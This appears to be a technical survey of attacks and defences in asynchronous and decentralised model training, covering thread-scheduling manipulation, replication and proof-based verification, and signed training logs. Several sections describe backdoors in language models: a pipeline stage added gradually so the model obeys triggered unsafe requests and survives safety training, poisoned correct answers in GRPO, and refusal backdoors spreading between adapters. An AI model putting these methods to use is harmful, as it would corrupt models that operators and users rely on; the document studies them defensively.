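Operating systems interrupt threads many times a second, so an interruption does not prove an attack. The routine would have to check how many model updates the thread had missed. It could read a counter of updates in the enclave's own memory, but it could not rely on a clock that the host controls. If the counter had risen too far during the pause, the thread would discard its gradient, fetch the current learning rate and start the step again. This is a limit on staleness, so the program would again have to combine the check and the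 write in a single operation.

It also matters whether the thread keeps its minibatch after a long pause. If it draws a new one each time, the host can keep pausing it until it draws a suitable minibatch. For the focused attack with 64 images per minibatch, that would take about 100,000 attempts on average. If the thread keeps its minibatch and recomputes the gradient, the host can delay the minibatch but cannot get rid of it.

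### Hiding which examples a thread reads

To choose uneven minibatches, the host must be able to tell what is in them. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues mention T-SGX, which stops the host from tracking memory accesses through page faults. But they warn that an attacker against SGX has many other low-noise channels, such as traces in the processor's caches.

A more general solution is to shuffle the data obliviously, which means that the pattern of memory accesses during the shuffle does not depend on the resulting order. The threads can then read the shuffled data from beginning to end, and the addresses they use do not reveal which example is where. Shuffling only the index numbers, as the PyTorch program does, is not enough.

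According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an oblivious sort with low hidden constants needs about

n · (log₂ n)²

swaps for n examples. For a million images, this is about 400 million swaps. If each image takes up 100 kilobytes, the swaps read about 80 terabytes, although the dataset itself is only 100 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes per second, one shuffle would take more than two hours, and the program would need a new one for every epoch.

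A customer could probably get some of this protection with much less overhead by shuffling the dataset once before uploading it in encrypted form. The host could still see which addresses were accessed, but it would not know which class of image each one held. The customer would also have to upload any public images instead of using the provider's copy. Neither measure would stop attacks that work with any minibatch, such as the indiscriminate attack with an old learning rate.

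### Repeating part of the training elsewhere

A client can also pay other companies to repeat some of the work. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, called RTTD. The client divides training into sub-runs of k steps. A primary server carries out all of them and returns the model after each one. The client chooses m of the sub-runs at random and, for each, sends the same starting model and instructions to n − 1 other servers.

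Honest servers will not return identical models, because random choices and hardware differ, but their models should behave alike. The client measures how differently each pair of models classifies partly masked examples. It assumes a minimum share of honest servers and looks for the group of distances with the smallest spread, which should be those between honest models. The client then uses a statistical test to check whether the primary server's distances fit this group.

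In the main experiments, eight of the 16 servers planted backdoors, each using a different strategy or trigger. Over 15 runs with varying settings, RTTD classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. The method also worked against attackers who knew how it measured distance and tried to make their models resemble honest ones.

Repeating m sub-runs of k steps each, with n servers in total, adds m · k · (n − 1) training steps. The CIFAR-10 run had 45 sub-runs of 2,000 steps. Jia and colleagues found that the statistical test needs about six honest servers, so a client might use eight in total. Checking one sub-run would then add 14,000 steps, about 16% of the original 90,000. If an attacker manipulates only one sub-run, checking one at random has a 1 in 45 chance of finding it. Because thread-scheduling attacks have to come near the end of training, a client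 who fears them could always check the last sub-run.

Dividing training into sub-runs should help even without the comparison. Each sub-run is a separate job that starts from settings and parameters supplied by the client, so a paused thread cannot carry an old learning rate into the next one. If the client lowers the rate only between sub-runs, both attacks that depend on an old rate should fail. A burst of updates from one state would still be possible within a sub-run.

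The comparison is less certain to expose a manipulated order. Jia and colleagues mention backdoors made by reordering data only in passing. They expect the resulting updates to look unusual beside those from random minibatches, but they did not test such an attack. Asynchronous training would also make honest models differ more, because each server would interleave its threads differently. In the researchers' experiments, raising the learning rate tenfold, to 0.1, caused a similar problem. The distances between honest models varied so much that RTTD could no longer identify the honest group accurately.

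RTTD also assumes that malicious servers do not collude. If they return similar models and are at least as numerous as the honest servers, the client may mistake them for the honest group.

### Checkpoints and disputes

In proof-of-learning, the trainer saves copies of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the segments between checkpoints and compares the results with the saved copies. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the verifier picks the segments in which the parameters changed most, because honest training usually changes them gradually. An update with a learning rate 100 times too large would probably fall into one of these segments. But if the log lists the old rate, the calculation is correct, and the verifier can detect the manipulation only if it knows that the rate was no longer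 allowed.

Attackers can also forge such logs. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which an adversary constructed logs that passed the check using fewer resources than honest training. *SciCheck*'s own method publishes a single hash for each epoch's checkpoints and keeps only the segments it later selects for checking, which limits storage to one epoch. *PoLO* (2025) checks checkpoints without replaying training. Each checkpoint must contain a watermark, a hidden mark derived from the previous checkpoint, and the model must still be accurate enough. The watermarks link the checkpoints, but a host could change the order of updates between two of them without removing the watermark.

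Verde gives a firmer guarantee about the computation. If several providers run the same training program and at least one is honest, the client obtains the correct result. When two final models differ, a referee compares hashes of the providers' checkpoints to find the interval in which the runs diverged. The providers repeat that interval with more frequent checkpoints until the referee finds the first step that differs. Another comparison narrows the dispute to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, which the referee can repeat on a modest computer. This is called optimistic verification because the detailed checking is needed only in a dispute.

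With 20 checkpoints per round, four rounds are enough to find one step among 160,000, and the repeated intervals add up to less than 6% of the training. The main drawback is that at least two providers must carry out the whole run.

Their results must also agree to the last bit, which is difficult because rounding in floating-point arithmetic can make a sum depend on the order of its operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs with different designs split long sums differently, so two honest providers can get different results from the same program.

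Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that performs these operations in a fixed order on all supported hardware. On an A100 GPU, it increased training time by 67% for a language model with a billion parameters and by 312% for a much smaller one. For the larger model, two providers would together need about 3.3 times the computing time of a single ordinary run.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a different solution in 2024. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the trainer computes with higher precision, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that another machine might make differently. Training slows by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. The record takes 18 megabytes per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a run of 90,000 steps would need about 1.6 terabytes.

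### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a trainer carried out a stated calculation without revealing the private data or model. The trainer writes the calculation as equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy them all. Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds or seconds, but producing one is slow. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that the proof must account for every intermediate value. For one step of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, although it handles one layer at a time.

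According to *VeriLoRA* (2025), the early system VeriML proved only randomly chosen training steps, and only for linear and shallow models. Current systems for language models, such as *VeriLoRA* and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), reduce the work by proving fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of added parameters.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well the finished model performs. The trainer publishes a commitment to the model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test. The table gives the reported proving times, which were measured on different hardware.

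| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Full training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Size not reported | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Test score of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

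Xia and colleagues estimate that a *VeriLoRA* step takes about a thousand times as much work as an ordinary step. At Kaizen's speed, a run of 90,000 steps would take more than two and a half years to prove. *zkLLMPoT* requires far less work because the amount does not depend on the length of training. It could reveal that a model performs badly, but a customer who receives the model can test that directly, and a bad score does not show whether the schedule caused it.

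A proof covers only the statement its designers wrote into the equations. For an asynchronous update, that statement would have to refer to both the model version the worker read and the version the server changed. Adding a condition such as a maximum staleness should then add very little computation, because comparing two numbers is trivial next to computing a gradient.

### Why asynchronous runs are hard to replay

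RepOps fixes the order of additions inside each operation, but not the order in which updates reach the model. If two honest providers each trained asynchronously, their workers would finish in different orders and their models would soon diverge. Verde's referee would have to declare one of them wrong, because the protocol allows only one valid execution. RepOps works only on a single GPU so far, and Arun and colleagues leave training across several GPUs to future work.

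The second provider could instead follow a log of the first one's schedule, computing each gradient from the listed model version and applying the updates in the listed order. The two results should then agree. But this tests only the calculations, because the second provider takes the schedule from the party it is supposed to check.

On a single computer with shared memory, an exact log may not be possible. Threads in the PyTorch example read and write the parameters without locks, so one thread can change the model while another is copying it. The copy may then mix parameters from before and after the change and match no single version of the model. To make the run replayable, the program would need locks around reading and writing the model, or a server that hands out complete versions. The threads could still compute their gradients in parallel.

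### What a log has to record

The entries below would let a verifier reconstruct an asynchronous run and look for the attacks described earlier. The list is inferred from how those attacks work.

| Recorded for each update | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Model version that the worker read | Bursts of updates from one state |
| Index numbers of the examples, with a hash of the data | Uneven minibatches, and missing or repeated examples |
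| Learning rate and any stored momentum | Old rates and old gradients brought back after a pause |
| Update count when the worker drew the minibatch | Minibatches held back before the worker read the model |
| Position at which the server applied the update | Delays and changes of order |
| Worker's identity and signature | Flooding and invented updates |

The count at which the worker drew its minibatch is easy to overlook. In the example with data points at 0 and 8, the nine selected gradients had zero staleness, so a log that started when each thread read the model would show no delay.

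The entries must also form a chain. If e(t) is the entry for update t and H is a cryptographic hash function, the server computes

h(t) = H(h(t−1), e(t))

and signs the result. Anyone who later removes, inserts or rearranges an entry changes every hash after it. The server has to run inside an enclave or under the customer's control, because a host that held the signing key could write a false log from the start. The position in the chain is also more reliable than a time of day, which the host may be able to falsify.

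*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) builds a chain of this kind for ordinary sequential training. Each record contains short fingerprints of the parameters and optimiser state before and after an update, and of the data used. The optimiser state includes the learning-rate schedule. The system pseudorandomly selects updates to replay only after recording their fingerprints, so the trainer cannot cheat only on updates that will escape a check. When the system replayed 1% of updates on a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

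If k updates are false and a replay always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one by replaying 1% of updates is

1 − 0.99^k.

The chance that random replays catch at least one false update is about 98% if there are 400 of them, but only 2% if there are two. Random replays alone would be a poor way to find a focused attack, which needs one to four oversized updates. Also replaying every update in the last epoch would help, because the host has to act then. In a run of 350 epochs, this would add less than 0.3% to the computation.

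Liu and Sharma also address a trainer that repeats a run until it gets the result it wants. The verifier issues a one-time number for each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, the trainer could restart until useful minibatches happened to fall near the end. The system relies on a recording program that the trainer can run but, by assumption, cannot forge. For speed, they protect this program by obfuscating its code, which justifies less trust than a formal proof would.

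An honest asynchronous run would fail these replays, because the system requires each update to start from the model that the previous one produced. To support asynchronous training, each record would also have to identify the older version that the worker read, and the worker would have to keep its copy of that version until the system had decided whether to replay the update.

### Which schedules are acceptable?

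A log can be complete and accurate even when the run it records is harmful. The next table is such a log for the three workers that started from x = 8, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Update | Version read | Gradient | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | −4 |

Every line of the log is correct, and replaying it gives exactly the same model. A verifier can object only by applying a rule about which schedules are allowed. For instance, a maximum staleness of 1 would make the third update invalid.

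Some rules are easy to state before training. Each update's learning rate must match the rate declared for the position at which the server applies it. Each worker must use its minibatches in the order given by a committed seed, without skipping any. A limit on staleness is harder to set, because a burst of updates computed from one model state may be no staler than the updates in normal training.

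None of these rules would catch a host that delays minibatches because of their contents, but statistical tests on a log can detect that kind of selection. The chance that nine honest updates in a row all come from the data point at 8 is 1 in 512. The stale-parameter attack would leave much clearer evidence, because it might end with hundreds of successive minibatches in which at least 28% of the images belong to one class. Normally, only about one minibatch in 300 would contain such a high share of that class.

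Tests can also find mild distortion that lasts for a whole run. In the earlier example, a host discarded minibatches until one class made up 13.3% of the accepted images instead of 10%. After 10,000 accepted minibatches of 64 images, the log would list about 85,000 images from that class. The expected number is 64,000, with a standard deviation of about 240.

A verifier can test only for properties its designers anticipated. For example, a test that checks the share of each class could miss a host that selects minibatches whose gradients resemble those of a backdoor, because this need not change those shares. The test must also tolerate natural patterns, since some examples take longer to process and arrive late even when nobody interferes. Its thresholds would therefore have to be based on honest runs on similar hardware.

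Verde has the strictest rule of the published systems, since it accepts only the one execution that the client's program defines. *Training Witnesses* in effect requires a staleness of zero. Its verification procedure checks the signatures, the final model, the declared training function, the continuity of the chain and the sampled replays, but not the order of the data. RTTD compares a server's result with those of other servers, which might expose an unusual order, though RTTD does not define what counts as unusual. None of the three has a rule for asynchronous schedules.

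One could extend Verde's rule to asynchronous training by fixing the order of all updates in advance, but fast workers would then have to wait for slow ones. A more flexible rule could accept a range of orders, but it would need a proof that no order in that range can do much harm. Existing convergence proofs do not establish this for neural networks when the host chooses delays based on the data.

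## Which of these protections exist in decentralised language-model training?

Decentralised language-model training includes tests of each contribution and limits on its size and age. The tests mostly check for false content, and the age limits are meant to keep training stable. In experiments, a single dishonest participant could plant a backdoor. The defences that stop such attacks usually assume that participants work in rounds or hold the same version of the model.

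### How participants share the work

Data centres usually exchange gradients after every training step, which would be far too slow over ordinary internet connections. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each worker trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. In each round, a worker took 30 steps on about 11.8 million tokens and compressed the change more than 146-fold. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could take part. Two smaller internet-based projects, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants.

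Covenant-72B still produces one new model per round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this shared step. Each learner works at its own speed, while a central program exchanges fragments of the model with the learners in the background. If one learner stalls, the others continue, and when the stalled learner resumes, it receives the updates it missed.

These methods require every participant to have enough memory for a whole model, which *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) lists as a basic limitation. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the network into stages, each a group of successive layers. A worker sends its stage's outputs, called activations, to a worker that holds the next stage, which later sends back the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations.

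*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that a public run of this type reached 7.5 billion parameters in 2025. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run, Pluralis-8B, with 8.6 billion parameters in seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, most with consumer GPUs, and training continued through 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide because workers can generate answers and send them back as text. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), relay servers distribute new versions of the model to the workers that generate answers. *ECHO-2* (2026) trains the model on a stable central cluster and uses workers spread over a wide area to generate answers.

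| System | What participants exchange | Asynchronous steps | Constraint on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Compressed changes after 30 steps | Uploading and scoring | All workers start a round from the same model |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Fragments of the model | Training and exchange | Fragments pass through one central program |
| Agora | Activations, their gradients and a few weights | Averaging of weights within a stage | Each batch passes through the stages in turn |
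| INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 | Answers and new model versions | Generating answers and training | Answers may lag only a limited number of versions behind |

### How Covenant-72B screens contributions

A component called Gauntlet selects which workers' changes to use in each round. It measures the loss on small batches of data before and after applying a worker's change, which is the test that Zeno++ approximates. To save time, it tests only some workers in each round and keeps a long-running ranking. It also runs quick checks on every worker, such as whether the worker is synchronised with the main model. Each worker is assigned a share of the data. If its change improves the loss more on other data than on that share, it receives a negative score, because it may have copied another worker's change.

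The system also scales each change relative to the median length, which should remove most of the effect of an old learning rate. The workers' rate falls from 0.00012 to 0.000012 during training, so a worker that returned near the end still using the peak rate might send a change about ten times too long, and the scaling would shorten it. The order of arrival should not matter, as in other synchronous rounds. Both points are inferences from the design, not results of an attack test.

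But arrival time can still determine whose changes count. The run keeps slightly more workers active than it needs, so a replacement is ready when one drops out. An attacker on the network could exclude a chosen worker by delaying its upload until the round ends. If every worker's share of the data is a similar sample of web text, the harm should be smaller than in the tests by Severi and colleagues, where a minority of clients held all the examples of the target class. A worker could also choose the order of its data within the 30 steps, since Gauntlet receives only the total change.

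### A backdoor from one stage

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied an attacker that holds one middle stage of a model. Post-training adapts a finished base model to a task, in this case conversations about finance. The attacker never handles the prompts or answers as text. Before the shared run, it retrains only its own stage of the public base model so that the model complies with unsafe requests containing a trigger word. During the run, it adds the difference between the retrained and original weights to its stage in small portions.

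The experiment used a model with one billion parameters, divided into four stages. With the trigger, the finished model complied with 94% of unsafe prompts, compared with about 20% after honest training. The validation loss hardly changed, so participants who watched only the loss would not notice the attack. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60% of the prompts.

When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, the safety training erased the backdoor. The attacker added the same total in both cases, so the timing of a false change can matter as well as its content.

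Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. In their set-up, only one worker held each stage, so there was no other worker doing the same job to compare it with.

### Comparing workers that hold the same stage

In *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), several workers hold each stage, and trusted verifiers between the stages check everything the workers send. A verifier keeps a running average m of the activations:

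m(t) = 0.9 · m(t−1) + 0.1 · (average of the workers' activations at step t).

It keeps a similar average for the gradients. It then measures how far each worker's signal is from the running average in four ways, and flags the worker if any of these distances falls outside the range set by recent honest signals. It excludes a worker after five violations, though 100 clean steps in a row reduce the count by one. It excludes a worker immediately for an extreme deviation.

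The main experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages. Each stage had eight workers, two of them malicious. The table gives the validation loss after 5,000 steps. A loss of 3.8 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.7 to choosing among more than 2,000.

| What malicious workers sent | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
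|---|---|---|
| Correct signals | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 3.89 | 3.89 (not detected) |
| Gradients with 10% of signs reversed | 3.99 | 3.98 (not detected) |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and the last two rows roughly support this. However, they acknowledge that backdoors remain a threat. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues barely affected the loss, so a small effect on the loss does not rule out a backdoor.

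The tests with signals from 100 steps earlier come closest to manipulated timing. But the old activations also belong to different text, so they would be the wrong input for the next stage even if the model had not changed. If a host paused an honest worker, that worker would process the current text with old weights, which the main experiments do not test. SENTINEL might accept the worker's signals or exclude the worker. With a larger model and more attackers, the verifiers caught every worker that sent old activations, but five of every eight workers they flagged were honest. A host might therefore be able to get an honest worker excluded by delaying it.

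SENTINEL also requires an honest majority at every stage and a warm-up with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the main experiments. The researchers ensured the honest majority by placing the same number of attackers at each stage. If 32 of the 128 workers were malicious and workers joined stages at random, there would be a more than 80% chance that at least one stage had four or more attackers among its eight workers, and therefore no honest majority. The paper's guarantee for random placement requires many more workers per stage.

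Agora assigns newcomers to whichever stage is short of workers. An attacker could exploit this by waiting for a shortage at the stage it wants, or by causing one. Agora verifies newcomers' software and limits how fast they join, partly to reduce the effect of stale weights. It also sends more batches to faster workers, so slowing the honest workers at a stage increases the others' share of the work. In tests with a one-billion-parameter model, training tolerated speed differences of 10 to 1 and worsened only when fewer than about 85% of workers joined the averaging. Those tests covered uneven hardware and failures but did not include an attacker choosing which workers to slow.

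### Correct answers that carry something harmful

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a rule typically gives each a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training assigns one advantage to a whole answer and, when that advantage is positive, makes every token in the answer more likely. If a correct answer also contains a harmful passage, training reinforces the passage too. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) exploited this in *Hail to the Thief*.

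If a share p of the n answers to a prompt are poisoned but correct, and the rest are wrong, each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and these advantages sum to n · √(p(1−p)). The sum is greatest at p = 1/2, which agrees with the paper's estimate of the best share for an attacker.

The main experiments had four participants, one of them malicious. The participants exchanged answers, and each updated its own copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Attacks succeeded in up to 100% of the honest models' answers within 50 iterations.

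The researchers tried two defences. The first, a probability check, runs each answer through the recipient's model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate language model judges whether the answer is correct and free of malicious content.

| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Probability check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
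| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| False arithmetic (2 + 2 = 5) | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models unlearned it after iteration 50 |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The judge also rejected some honest work. With the settings used in the main tests, it accepted only about 75% of good solutions to mathematics problems. When it gave a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, it accepted 95% of them, but it also accepted 86% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase.

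The long-answer attack is the closest to manipulated scheduling, because it works by selection. The attacker puts each question to the shared model 80 times and submits the longest answer with the highest reward. This answer passes the probability check because every token comes from the model. A host that could read the answers should be able to do something similar without taking part in training, by letting long correct answers through and holding back short ones. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a maximum length, but this would not help against a host that selects answers for some other property.

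Participants in these experiments exchanged all their answers before updating their models, and the probability check requires everyone to hold the same model. In asynchronous training, the checker would need a copy of every older version that might have produced an incoming answer. Checking an older version's answer against the current model could reject honest work. If one token in 1,000 fell outside the current model's 50 most likely tokens, a 500-token answer would fail about 39% of the time. The judge does not need to know which version produced an answer, but like the probability check, it examines only the answers that arrive.

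TOPLOC, a check from the company Prime Intellect, also verifies that the expected model processed an answer. The worker sends a compact fingerprint of some of the model's internal activations along with the text. A verifier runs the text through the same model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. This should expose a worker that used a different model or version, if the verifier knows which one to expect. It does not reveal which other answers someone held back.

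Blagoev and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which another participant uses a public random seed and Verde's reproducible operations to reproduce an answer exactly. If workers cannot choose the seed, they cannot pick the most useful of 80 attempts. But a host could still delay or drop answers after workers generate them.

### How old an answer may be

*Train High, Ship Low* (2026) describes how INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 limit the lag. INTELLECT-2's workers may use a model version that is a few updates old while a new one spreads through the relay servers. ECHO-2 sets a maximum staleness S. It also cites an analysis in which stale answers bias the gradient by an amount of order S times the learning rate. Doubling S would therefore require roughly halving the learning rate to keep the same bound.

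A system can also correct for age by reweighting. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.2 under the model version that generated it and has a probability of 0.3 under the current one. The learner multiplies the token's contribution by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, but usually limits this ratio so that no single update changes the model too much. If the ratio is limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, the factor becomes 1.2. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adapts such limits to staleness and tests them on a model with 30 billion parameters, with one or eight training steps between broadcasts of new weights.

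These methods are designed to make training fast and stable. *Stale but Stable* tested lag set by the experimenters, and nobody appears to have tested an age limit against an attacker who chooses which answers arrive late.

Theory does not cover that attacker either. Like Dahan and Levy, *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) assumes that delays are at least approximately independent of the data. It justifies this assumption for a setting with a fixed stream of prompts, many concurrent workers and a collection process that loses no answers. Reweighting does not help against a host that selects answers by their content, because it corrects for which model version generated an answer, not for the probability that the answer arrived.

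An age limit can cause such a bias even without an attacker. Suppose half the prompts are easy and take one update's time to answer, while the rest are hard and take five. If the learner discards anything more than four updates old, it trains only on easy prompts. A host could delay the answers to any group of prompts it can recognise, and so exclude them in the same way. With relay servers, it might not have to handle the answers at all, because withholding new model versions from chosen workers would make their answers too old.

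### Backdoors that spread between neighbours

Some organisations fine-tune a shared model without a central server. Each organisation trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on its private data. In every round, each organisation exchanges adapters with its neighbours in a network and averages theirs with its own. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) that a backdoor can spread this way when one of 16 participants trains its adapter to refuse any request containing a trigger word.

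The attacker's neighbours never trained on a poisoned example, but after 24 rounds they refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model and data. In one of these settings, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78%. Its refusal rate had stayed near normal for the first twelve rounds, so an early check of the model's behaviour could have missed the attack.

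The CHORUS defence tests each adapter before the recipient merges it. One test includes an example of a refusal in the prompt and counts how often the adapter copies it. Backdoored adapters copy the refusal more often, even if the trigger word in the prompt differs from the backdoor's own. All recipients of an adapter share their scores and reject the adapter if most of them see refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

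The other test looks for a refusal that the sender's adapter has memorised. For a piece of text y, let Δ(y) be the average rise in its log-probability per token when the prompt already contains y as an example. The recipient compares the sender's adapter with its own:

r(y) = Δ_sender(y) / Δ_own(y).

If neither adapter has memorised y, the example affects both similarly and the ratio is near 1. An adapter trained to produce y already gives it a high probability, so the example adds little and the ratio is near 0.

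CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round and cut the average refusal rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%. It rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. In the setting where the researchers compared the individual tests, each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters. Training with CHORUS took three to four times as long.

The tests should rarely reject an honest adapter for arriving late, because they check for memorised refusals rather than differences from the other adapters. Merging an old adapter would still pull the recipient's model back towards an earlier state.

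The vote depends more on timing. Biswas and colleagues assume that attackers take part in every round and send their adapters to all their neighbours, most of whom are honest. Without common rounds, recipients might score different versions of the sender's adapter. Someone who delayed the scores could also leave each recipient to decide alone.

### Gossip learning

Gossip learning has no common rounds. Each participant sends its model to a few randomly chosen others whenever it finishes an update, and they merge it on arrival. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026) write in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* that protection against poisoning remains an open problem in such asynchronous, push-based systems. They point out that earlier defences for training without a server assume synchronous rounds.

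They offer a method called RankGuard, which trains models that rank search results, not language models. In a network of 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, one attack without any defence lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.42 to 0.09. With RankGuard, each node tests an incoming model on its own past searches and the results its user clicked. If X is the incoming model's score on a search minus the score of the node's own model, and N is the number of past searches, the node calculates

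t = √N · (average of X) / (standard deviation of X)

and gives the incoming model a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−4t)). For example, an incoming model might score worse by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A node with 100 past searches gives it a weight of 1.8%, but a node with only four gives it 31%. New nodes are therefore much easier to influence.

Gregoriadis and colleagues report that RankGuard beat five other defences in most settings, including some where attackers knew how it worked. However, they assume that nodes choose their contacts fairly and that messages between honest users arrive intact. In their simulation, the nodes took turns, which kept the honest models at nearly the same stage of training. A stale honest model should usually score worse than the node's own model and so receive little weight.

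Flooding could be a greater danger, because nodes following the published procedure merge every model they receive, with no limit per sender. If each merge gave a harmful model a weight of 1.8%, merging 100 copies in a row would replace about 84% of a node's model, unless the node trained or received honest models in between.
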